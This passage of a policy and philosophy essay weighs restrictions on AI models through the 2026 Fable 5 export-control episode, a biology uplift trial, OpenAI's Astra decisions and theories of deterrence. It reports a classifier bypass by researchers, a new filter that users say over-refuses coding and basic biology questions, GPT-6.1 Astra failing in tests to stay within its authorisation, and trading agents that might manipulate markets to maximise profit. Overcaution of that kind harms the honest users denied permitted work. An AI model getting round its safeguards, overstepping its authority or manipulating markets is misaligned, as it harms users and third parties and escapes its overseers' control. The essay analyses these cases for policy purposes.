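Substitutes also reduce the cost of a ban. If honest users could get nearly everything they need from a rival model, they would lose much less than $500 each. The $0.5 billion must therefore be their loss after switching to the best alternative, and the harm prevented must likewise be measured after malicious users have switched.

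A ban also has to be better than milder measures. A filter might stop 80 per cent of the harm and cost honest users only $50 million. Even if the ten could do nothing without the model, replacing the filter with a ban would prevent another $200 million of harm at an extra cost of $450 million. The filter is the better choice if it does stop 80 per cent. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that kind of question in June 2026.

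### The Fable 5 order

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and that capability.

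Amazon researchers found a way past some of them. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House, and senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

They failed, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that a company that ignores such an order faces criminal and civil penalties. To avoid those penalties, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within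 hours, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could do the same.

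On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. After Fable 5 returned on 1 July, some users complained that it restricted coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

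Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government in exchange for the government lifting the controls. The Commerce Department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

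### The government's side

The test results come from Anthropic, which wanted to put its flagship product back on sale. The government has published much less. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives were still asking for the factual basis of the order. Duncan (2026) wrote in *Lawmakers demand answers* that the administration had given no official explanation.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest defence. He wrote on social media that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that the administration had then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused." Sacks argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss as minor a bypass that made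 the weapon usable. He hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return quickly, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026).

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, it is unclear which evaluation persuaded the department that the old safeguards were too weak.

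Two unnamed White House officials gave a different kind of reason in a Washington Post article carried by The Spokesman-Review, *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*. They said the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that roughly fifty more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic revoked that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name. Officials had begun to consider export controls before Amazon found anything, because they doubted that Anthropic was keeping the model in safe hands, a concern that testing Fable 5 against other models cannot resolve.

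Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere, so the marginal risk of the reported results was close to zero. But the tests don't rule out a more complete bypass, and the officials could still have feared that someone would find one and reach the full capability of Mythos 5, which no other model matched. If an 18-day suspension cost users $200 million and a complete bypass would have led to $10 billion of harm, the suspension was worth it as long as it cut the probability of that harm by more than 2 percentage points.

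Nobody in the government has published such an estimate. Anthropic points out that no one had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. It had also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a small breach would usually expose only harmless answers. That design is a good reason to expect most bypasses to be minor, but it doesn't show that all of them will be.

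More than a hundred security experts and technology executives signed an open letter against the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They agreed with Anthropic that several other models could find the same flaws, but also argued that the order deprived defenders of the best tools. These arguments are in tension, because a defender can switch to GPT-5.5 as easily as an attacker can. The letter is more convincing if Fable 5 was better at other defensive work, or if switching in a hurry was itself disruptive.

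### What the lawyers made of it

The order was the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review (2026). Lutnick relied partly on a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this finding had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive capabilities. But the firm knew of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Concern about Chinese military hackers does not obviously justify cutting off access for people who pose no similar risk, such as an accountant in Canada.

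In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework at least plausible. He thought the government could defend a ban on all foreign access only as a preventive measure, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. On his reading, the legal and practical cases both depended on whether the safeguards were adequate, which was disputed.

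It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters. The department had long treated remote access to software as outside its export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concluded that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain." One of Anthropic's customers sued, and a court might have settled the question, but the customer dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

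In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the members of Congress asked about marginal risk: whether the worrying capability was unique to one model or also present in others that remained unrestricted, including open-weight ones. They also asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

One of the unnamed officials said the administration did not intend to act against other models. A rule based only on the capability that Amazon reported would have covered GPT-5.5 as well. Either officials had evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals, or they acted partly on their distrust of the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that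 an earlier dispute with the Pentagon was the reason. Sacks denied any connection.

The order may also work as a deterrent. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. A company thinking of skipping the review has reason to fear that its model could be taken offline, as Fable 5 was for eighteen days. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* complains that the government thereby created the compulsory approval system that the executive order had ruled out.

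Anthropic has since proposed a way to judge future cases. It would score a bypass on four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The first criterion is the same as marginal risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a standard under which its own case would have scored low, but the government has not offered an alternative.

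### From test scores to the laboratory

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic compared models with one another. Testing whether a model helps a person do something difficult in the physical world is harder. AI models do well on written biology tests, including questions about laboratory work, which has raised fears that they could help a beginner make a pathogen. But a beginner also has to handle the equipment, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong.

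*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to mean much.

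The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further through the steps of a task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

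That range is wide enough to reverse a decision. In the example of the million users, each malicious user has a 1 per cent chance of success with the model. If the model makes success 1.4 times as likely, the chance without it is about 0.7 per cent. A ban then prevents around $290 million of harm, which is less than the $500 million it costs. At 2.62 times, it prevents about $620 million and is worth having. At 0.74 times, it makes the harm more likely. (A ratio from one set of laboratory tasks would not carry over neatly to a real attack, so these sums only show how much depends on it.)

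The trial has other limits. It tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The participants were beginners, so the results are not much of a guide to how AI would help a trained biologist, who may be the more dangerous user. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The trial is good evidence that a high score on a biology test doesn't translate directly into success in the lab, but it only weakly supports the claim that a 2026 model would be safe if used by someone who wanted to cause an epidemic.

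### How long a lead lasts

Even if a model's marginal risk is high on the day of its release, it falls as other developers catch up. Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can withdraw them. Kapoor and Narayanan gave no measurement for their figure of a few months, but others have tried to measure the gap. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick in June 2026 also put Chinese open-weight models only months behind the leading American ones.

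An average over many benchmarks can be misleading about a particular skill. Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws in Amazon's report, so there was no gap for that task, but Anthropic knew of no model that equaled the full capability of Mythos 5. To know how much time a restriction will gain, a government would have to measure the gap for the specific capability that worries it.

The gap also affects how long a restriction should last. If the figures in the example are yearly amounts and an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months, a year-long ban prevents $250 million of harm and costs $500 million. This assumes that malicious users switch to the open model and honest users find it a poor replacement. If officials lift the ban as soon as the open model appears, it prevents the same harm and costs only $125 million. Restrictions on capability should therefore have a review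 date, when officials test the available alternatives again.

Restricting a technology can encourage others to develop alternatives. According to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by MeriTalk (2026), the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 renewed other countries' efforts to depend less on American AI. If those efforts succeed, the next similar order will remove a smaller share of the world's AI capability.

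### Two decisions about Astra

Two decisions OpenAI made in September 2026 show the difference between restricting a capability and restricting a model because of its propensity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the policy it uses to match safeguards to capabilities. It released the model anyway, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

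Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In the first case OpenAI was worried about what users might do with the model, and in the second about what the model might do while working for them.

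OpenAI could hold back the dangerous part of GPT-6 Astra and leave the rest available. Someone who uses the model to translate contracts loses nothing if it refuses to break into networks. A tendency to exceed instructions is much harder to restrict separately because it can appear in any task that gives the model tools, and OpenAI withheld the whole model.

The calculation is different too. Suppose an agent has a million honest users who each give it a hundred tasks a month. It oversteps its instructions in one task in 10,000, and one overstep in a thousand does $1 million of damage. The agent would then cause ten damaging incidents and $10 million of harm a month. Screening customers would prevent none of this harm because no user is malicious, but retraining the agent to overstep half as often would prevent half of it.

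The objection about substitutes is also weaker here. A criminal who loses one tool looks for another because he wants to cause harm. Honest users of a faulty agent don't want the harm, so they won't look for another way to cause it. They might still cause it by accident if they switch to a competing agent with the same fault.

Propensity seems to predict harm better than capability when systems act on their own, as the incidents caused by AI agents in 2026 suggest. Capability still matters, because an agent that oversteps its instructions can do only as much damage as its abilities and permissions allow. Propensity is also harder to test, since it can shift with the model's instructions. A developer that finds a bad propensity can at least try to train it away and then release the model, as OpenAI may yet do with GPT-6.1 Astra. A dangerous capability stays dangerous until defences improve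 or the developer finds a way to remove it.

### When evidence would come too late

People who favour early restriction argue against waiting for evidence because some harms can't be reversed. A bank can refund a customer after a fraud, and a developer can fix a filter after someone gets past it, but nobody can undo a pandemic. If a government waits for proof that a model causes harm of that kind, it will get the proof only after the harm has happened. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* puts the case for the June order in similar terms: officials should stop the spread of the capability first and settle the technical merits later.

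Delaying a technology can be justified even when it is unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose officials think there is a 1 in 20 chance that a new model would make a pandemic much easier to cause. If it would, releasing it would add $40 billion of expected harm a year. A six-month laboratory trial would settle the question, but withholding the model until then would cost its users $250 million. Releasing it during the trial would cause $1 billion of expected harm over the six months, so the officials should delay the release. If they thought the chance was only 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $200 million, which is less than the cost of the delay.

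The strength of the reply depends on whether the release can be reversed. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users within hours, so a government can sometimes allow the release of a hosted model and watch for early signs of trouble. Withdrawal doesn't help if someone has already obtained what he needed from the model. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so the case for testing it before release is much stronger.

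Even when the harm would be irreversible, officials still need to consider substitutes. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that is already public, the delay in the example costs $250 million without preventing any harm. The delay is also justified only because a trial will end it. Officials can imagine a catastrophe for every new model, so without a test that a model could pass, they would have a reason to hold all of them back indefinitely.

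Laboratory trials, comparisons with older models and failed attacks can provide evidence without a catastrophe, but it is hard to get that evidence in time. Hong and colleagues ran their trial over a summer, and by the time they published the results, developers had moved on to newer models. The 30 days of early access in the US scheme would be enough to repeat Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models, but much too short for another trial like Hong's.

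## Whether those who have done no wrong may be restricted

Holding back a model until a trial shows whether it is safe can have a net benefit for society. But the users who lose access in the meantime have done nothing wrong, and a net benefit doesn't show that a government may impose the loss on them. Deterring misuse by punishing it seems to avoid this difficulty because only wrongdoers suffer, but philosophers have objected to deterrence for about two hundred years.

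### The offender as a warning

The jurist Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach held that the state may punish someone who breaks the law because it warned him. Hegel, in *Philosophy of Right*, replied that the warning itself still has to be justified. He compared a threat, which tries to control people through fear, to a man raising a stick at a dog. He thought the state owed people the respect due to free beings, and added that a threat may provoke someone to prove his freedom by defying it.

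Hegel thought that a crime violates right itself, not just a particular victim, and that punishment restores the right that the crime denied. He accepted that deterrent effects were worth studying, for instance when choosing between kinds of punishment, but only once it was clear that punishing the person was just. On this view, what the robber did would have to justify the thirty-year minimum for using a machine gun, and whether the sentence deterred other robbers would be secondary.

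Hart's view of criminal law as a choosing system partly answers the objection that deterrence treats people like dogs. A person who takes a penalty into account when making plans is using his reason, which a dog cannot do. This answer is weaker when the penalty is so severe that it leaves him nothing to weigh.

Hegel's objection concerns everyone who hears the threat, while the legal scholar Jacob Bronsther is more concerned with the person who suffers when the state carries it out. His *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment* (2018) starts from the premises that punishment is so burdensome that it has to deter crime to be worth having, and that the state must not sacrifice people to reduce harms or threats they are not responsible for. A convicted fraudster is not responsible for what would-be fraudsters do, yet the state makes him suffer to warn them. Bronsther calls this the "Means Problem".

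A utilitarian can answer that the fraudster's suffering prevents more suffering elsewhere, but the same answer would justify punishing an innocent person if that also prevented more suffering. A retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, can say that the fraudster gets what he deserves and that deterrence is a welcome by-product. Bronsther doubts that deserved punishment would always deter enough. If a thief deserved to lose only as much as he took, the penalty for stealing a compact disc would be one compact disc, and stealing would be profitable because most thieves go unpunished. Bronsther also asks whether the world would be better if the state made car thieves suffer in secret, with no effect on crime. Anyone who says no needs a justification for punishing them other than desert.

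Bronsther's own answer starts from what an offender does to everyone, not just his victim. People who park a car rely more on others' willingness to leave it alone than on the police. Each person who is prepared to steal makes that reliance less safe, much as each factory adds to a city's smog. Everyone else runs higher risks, pays for precautions and gives up some things they would like to do. Bronsther calls this general threat "criminality", and argues that an offender has a duty to repair his contribution to it. The state can make him do so by using his punishment to reduce future crime. If he is still committed to crime, he is also partly responsible for the present threat, and the state may punish him in collective self-defence.

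The idea of repair is the weakest part of this argument. A lower risk of theft next year does not help someone who bought an alarm last year and has since moved away. Bronsther would reply that the offender owes the debt to society as a whole, so that over time the average threat is what it would have been without him.

In *The Corrective Justice Theory of Punishment*, Bronsther (2021) draws three limits on punishment from the argument. Punishment must deter more efficiently than the alternatives. It must not harm the offender more than repairing his own contribution requires. It must also not be wildly out of proportion to the harm it prevents, so a car thief should not get thirty years even if no shorter sentence would work.

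These limits matter for AI misuse that is hard to trace. In Becker's model, a low chance of conviction calls for a heavier penalty. But in Bronsther's account, a fraudster who is caught must repair only his own contribution to crime, even if ninety-nine others escaped. A state that accepts this can't make up for poor detection simply by raising the penalty. It has to catch more people or restrict the means of committing the crime, and a restriction falls partly on people who owe no repair.

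### Confining people for what they might do

American courts have considered that kind of burden mostly in cases about detention. In 1986, federal prosecutors charged Anthony Salerno, whom they described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and asked a judge to hold him until trial because he was dangerous. An appeals court ruled the law allowing this unconstitutional, reasoning that criminal law holds people accountable for what they have done, not what they might do. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It classed the detention as regulation rather than punishment, because Congress meant to prevent danger and the detention was not excessive for that purpose.

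The majority relied heavily on the safeguards in the statute. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "in our society liberty is the norm" and detention without trial the "carefully limited exception". The statute applied only to people arrested for especially serious crimes. Prosecutors had to prove at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. The accused could have a lawyer, question witnesses and appeal quickly, and a separate law limited how long he could wait for trial.

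Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in his dissent that calling a restriction "regulation" could excuse almost anything. If Congress found that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, and that much of it happens at night, he argued, the majority's reasoning would let it impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job. The Fable 5 order, which covered every foreign national, likewise restricted people for belonging to a group, though losing access to a model is a much smaller burden than staying at home every night.

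Ten years after *Salerno*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered detention that could last indefinitely in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children repeatedly over several decades. He was about to leave prison when Kansas asked a court to confine him under a new law on "sexually violent predators". He testified that he could not control the urge when under stress, and that the only sure way to stop was to die. The Court upheld his confinement by five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that dangerousness alone would not ordinarily justify indefinite commitment. The state also had to prove something like a mental abnormality that made it difficult or impossible for the person to control his dangerous behaviour.

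Thomas reasoned that people who lack adequate control over their behaviour are unlikely to respond to the threat of confinement, so the Kansas law could not be meant as a deterrent. He used this as evidence that the confinement was not punishment. The failure of deterrence is also part of the moral justification for confinement. The state usually protects the public by threatening people with punishment and leaving the choice to them, and it may go further with someone who cannot be deterred this way. Thomas compared such confinement to quarantine for an untreatable, highly contagious disease. Kansas had to prove its case again every year, beyond reasonable doubt, or let the person go.

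In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Court made the condition more precise. Kansas argued that it did not have to prove any lack of control, while the state's highest court had required proof that the person could not control himself at all. Justice Stephen Breyer rejected both positions and required "proof of serious difficulty in controlling behavior". He feared that civil commitment could otherwise become a tool of retribution or general deterrence, which belong to criminal law. He cited an estimate that 40 to 60 per cent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, one of Michael Crane's two diagnoses. If a diagnosis and a prediction of danger were enough, a state might hold a large share of its prisoners after their sentences ended. Colb (2002) writes in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane* that the state may confine most dangerous people only as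 punishment for a crime, but may confine a small minority to prevent future harm.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought self-control was the wrong test. A man may have "a will of steel", he wrote in dissent, and still be dangerous because he is under the delusion that every woman he meets is inviting his advances. The people who worry governments most about technology often have excellent self-control too. Someone who spends months preparing an attack in which he expects to die may be no easier to deter than Hendricks was, but only because he does not care about the sentence. The reasoning in *Crane* would leave him to the criminal law, which can act once he attempts the crime or conspires with others. Being impossible to deter therefore justifies preventive confinement only when it comes from a lack of control. (*Salerno* required no finding about self-control, but it covered only people already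 under arrest, and for a limited time.)

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but want firm limits on how it does so. They argue that the state should presume people harmless and detain them as dangerous only in exceptional cases. Even then, it should use the least restrictive measure that will work and review the detention regularly.

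Such limits are needed partly because officials have a reason to be too cautious. *Law, liberty and technology* (Brownsword and Harel, 2019) attributes this to regret. Everyone can see the mistake if officials release a man who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if they hold a man who would have done nothing. The same is true of licences, because a harmless person who is refused one never gets a chance to prove the officials wrong.

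### From people to objects

Taking away an object is usually a much smaller burden than detention, and it implies nothing about the people who lose the object. A court that commits a man like Hendricks finds that he, in particular, is dangerous, whereas a legislature can ban private stocks of smallpox while presuming that every virologist is harmless. Thomas's opinion in *Hendricks* quotes a passage about restraints that everyone has to accept for the common good, from a 1905 decision that upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination.

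However, a general ban gives someone who wants the device no hearing of the kind Salerno had, with a lawyer and witnesses, and proof of his good character would make no difference. A licensing system lets him make his case, but officials would then be judging individuals again, and they would need to give reasons and allow appeals.

Bronsther wrote his rule against sacrificing people with punishment in mind, but harmless would-be owners seem to have a stronger claim under it than offenders do, because they have added nothing to the threat. A defender of the ban can reply that the government is not using them. The fraudster's punishment is itself the warning, so deterrence depends on his suffering. The harmless owner's loss prevents nothing, and the government would spare him if it could tell him apart from the dangerous ones. Many people find it easier to accept harm as a side effect than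 as a means. A shopkeeper who loses a week's trade because the police have closed the street around an unsafe building can complain about the loss, but not that anyone made an example of him. Still, unlike the fraudster, neither the shopkeeper nor the harmless owner has done anything wrong.

Another reply is that a ban also protects the people who lose the device from other people's devices. Whether that makes up for the loss depends on the size of the danger. Suppose the ten thousand would-be owners live in a city of a million people, the device is worth $1,000 a year to each of them, and everyone in the city is equally likely to be a victim. If a ban prevents $20 million of harm a year, it saves twice what it costs. But each resident gains only $20 worth of safety, so each harmless would-be owner is $980 worse off, and the benefit goes mainly to people who never wanted the device. The would-be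 owners benefit overall only if the ban prevents more than $1 billion of harm a year, a hundred times the $10 million at which it becomes worthwhile for the city as a whole.

A ban on something like smallpox could meet the higher standard, and the government could then justify it even to the people it restricts. If a ban doesn't meet that standard, the city could compensate those people. A little over $10 a year from each of the other 990,000 residents would cover the loss, although many people would then falsely claim to have wanted the device in order to be paid.

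Money can't replace everything people lose when a technology is restricted. People use AI models to write, do research and earn a living, and a government can't easily compensate them for articles they couldn't write or experiments they couldn't run. Senator Feinstein's proposal on bomb-making information raised the same problem for teachers and novelists. This is another reason to withhold a narrow function, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, instead of a whole model.

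Ashworth and Zedner's limits on detention also work quite well for technologies. They would mean preferring a filter to a ban wherever a filter is enough, and setting a review date for any restriction. As with detention in Kansas, the restriction could lapse unless the government proved its case again.

### Possession offences

A possession offence is open to the objections against both deterrence and incapacitation, because it threatens punishment to keep an object from people who may be harmless. If the Pennsylvania man convicted of possessing machine guns never meant to hurt anyone, he is punished to warn other people and because of what someone might do with such guns.

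Someone convicted of keeping banned guns is in a different position from the harmless person who obeys the ban. The law was public, and he could have avoided conviction by giving up the guns. Feuerbach made the same argument, but it shows only that the offender had fair warning. It doesn't answer Hegel's question about what justifies the threat.

Bronsther can answer part of it. An illegal collector may add to the danger by buying from dealers who also supply robbers, or by keeping guns that a burglar could steal, and he then has something to repair. A careful collector who bought from another careful collector has added very little danger, so on Bronsther's account he owes very little punishment. The ten-year maximum would then be hard to defend in his case, though a judge can impose less.

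How the object would cause harm therefore matters a great deal. Smallpox in a home freezer could escape through a power cut or a broken vial, whatever its owner intends. Keeping it there is dangerous in itself, as drunk driving is, so the state can forbid it without predicting anyone's choices. A machine gun in a locked safe is different because it will hurt nobody unless someone decides to take it out and fire it. Ashworth's criticism of possession offences that rest on risk alone is strongest here, since the owner goes to prison for a decision he has not made and may never make.

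The British offence covering image models for child sexual abuse avoids much of this difficulty, because it applies only to models with that purpose, which have few innocent uses. A general open-weight model on a home computer is more like the gun in the safe, but has many more lawful uses. A ban on keeping such models would make criminals of people who downloaded one to summarise their email. Restricting the developer before release would also deprive those people of the model, but would not expose them to prison.

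### Crimes made impossible

Governments can also try to prevent wrongdoing by design, without threatening or punishing anyone. Brownsword and Harel call this "technological management". Their examples include a digital file that users cannot copy and a supermarket trolley that customers cannot take away from the shop. They also quote the criminologist Pat O'Malley on speeding. A device in a car might merely warn the driver or report him to a central registry, or it might make speeding impossible by slowing the car down by remote control.

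In a 2006 article, the law professor Edward Cheng argued that legislators should pay more attention to what he calls "structural laws", which work through people's surroundings, as a speed hump does. The main example in Michael Rich's 2013 article "Should We Make Crime Impossible?" is technology that stops drunk people from driving. An AI model's refusal to write code for an attack is a similar kind of restriction, as long as nobody finds a way round it.

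Designing a technology so that it cannot be used for a crime has a moral advantage that critics can overlook. If nobody can commit the crime, the state does not have to punish some people to deter others, so the Means Problem, the objection that deterrence uses people as means, does not arise. The state does not have to threaten anyone either. Hegel, who compared deterrence by threat to raising a stick to a dog, might still have objected, since putting a dog behind a fence shows it no more respect than threatening it does.

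Brownsword and Harel describe a similar worry. A rule tells people what they ought to do, while technological management changes what they are able to do. A customer whose trolley locks at the edge of the car park has not decided to respect the shop's property. People may learn what they owe one another partly by making such decisions and answering for them in public. A law against theft may also teach people to respect others' property where there is no lock. And the state may stop condemning a serious wrong if it treats it only as a risk to manage.

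These losses seem small when restrictions prevent the worst harms. Hardly anyone becomes a better person by choosing not to release a pathogen, and the possible victims would gladly have everyone lose that opportunity for moral growth. Brownsword and Harel note that utilitarians may welcome a world in which punishment is no longer needed. They add that design could replace many safety offences under which courts now convict people without proof of intent or negligence. The argument from moral character is more convincing for everyday temptations, such as copying an essay or reading a partner's messages. Even there, a model's refusal removes only one way to do the wrong, so the user still has to decide whether to look for another.

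Disobedience is harder to replace. People sometimes break a law in protest, and Brownsword and Harel add that frequent violations can show that a rule is too burdensome. They mention the street artist Banksy, whose work many people admire even though they think graffiti should be a crime. People who break a ban can argue publicly at trial that it is wrong. But if a model refuses a request, the only record may be an entry in the developer's logs, and the company that wrote the filter may be the only one to see it. A government that relies on such filters could require developers to publish what their models refuse and have a person review the refusals that users dispute.

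## Whether AI systems can be deterred

A model that refuses to write attack code restricts the person who asked for it. But an AI agent can also break into a network that nobody asked it to enter, and then there may be nobody to punish for misusing it. The developer can retrain the agent or take away its tools, and some legal scholars think the law could also deter it.

In 2015, Swiss police seized a computer program called Random Darknet Shopper. The program was an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It had bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which were displayed in a gallery. The police later returned the program and all its purchases except the ecstasy.

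In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch use the story to introduce "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does what would be a crime for a person and no identifiable person is criminally at fault. The art project was a fairly easy case, because American prosecutors, for instance, could have charged the people who supplied the bitcoin or hosted the exhibition. A harder case would be a program that is built to buy supplies for student rooms but starts buying drugs, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

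### The deterrence turn

Nerantzi and Sartor study hard AI crime in financial markets. After the "flash crash" of 2010, which caused about a trillion dollars of losses in twenty minutes, investigators traced misleading orders to Navinder Sarao, a trader in the UK. His software followed a strategy he had chosen, so he could answer for it. A newer kind of trading agent receives only a goal, such as making as much profit as possible, and develops its own strategy. That strategy may involve misleading other traders if doing so is most profitable, even if the agent's owner neither intended this nor could have foreseen it.

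If an AI agent carries out a crime but its owner lacks the guilty mind that the crime requires, the owner cannot be blamed for that crime. The agent can carry out a plan intentionally, in the legal sense, but it cannot respond to moral reasons, so blaming it makes no sense either. Courts could convict someone without blame, which would undermine a basic principle of criminal law, or leave the matter to civil penalties, which may be smaller than the profit from the crime. Nerantzi and Sartor instead propose a "deterrence turn", which would create a separate system of sanctions for AI agents, solely for prevention, and keep ordinary criminal law for the humans involved.

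Critics of Becker's model say that people are less rational than it assumes, and that the state wrongs people if it punishes them only to influence behaviour. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither criticism applies to a machine that is built to maximise a goal and has no moral rights. They call such a machine a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

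A *machina economica* has a utility function, which scores every outcome in a common unit. Suppose a sales agent could earn an extra €20,000 by raising a price, but would lose 15 percentage points of market share, and each point is worth €2,000 in its utility function. The lost market share counts for €30,000, so the agent does not raise the price. A legal sanction would enter the calculation as another loss.

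In the paper's main example, market manipulation is worth 10 units to a trading agent if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because of the damage to its reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent and there is no legal sanction, the expected utility of manipulation is

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

and the agent manipulates the market. With a sanction of 100 for detected manipulation, it is

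0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

and the agent trades honestly.

Any sanction above 38 would have been enough here. A sanction of 100 leaves a margin for error and deters the agent as long as the chance of detection is above about 8 per cent. Nerantzi and Sartor think the sanction for a crime should exceed both the victims' loss and the offender's gain, but they don't want it to be unlimited. An agent may occasionally have a good reason to break a rule, as a person does in an emergency, and investigators may sometimes blame the wrong agent.

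Engineers could give a *machina economica* different kinds of goals:

- A *machina economicissima* counts only its user's interests. It obeys the law when the expected sanction makes disobedience a bad bargain.
- A *machina benevolens* also counts the interests of everyone else its actions affect. This might work for a self-driving car that tries to minimise the total harm in an unavoidable crash, but most agents would have far too many effects to estimate.
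- A *machina legalis* treats the law as a command. It rules out illegal actions and chooses the best of the rest.

Nerantzi and Sartor would design sanctions with the *machina economicissima* in mind. They compare it to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what it may do to him. Such a machine needs only one mechanism to handle both profits and penalties. Unlike a machine that always keeps its contracts, it can also break one and pay compensation when that is more efficient.

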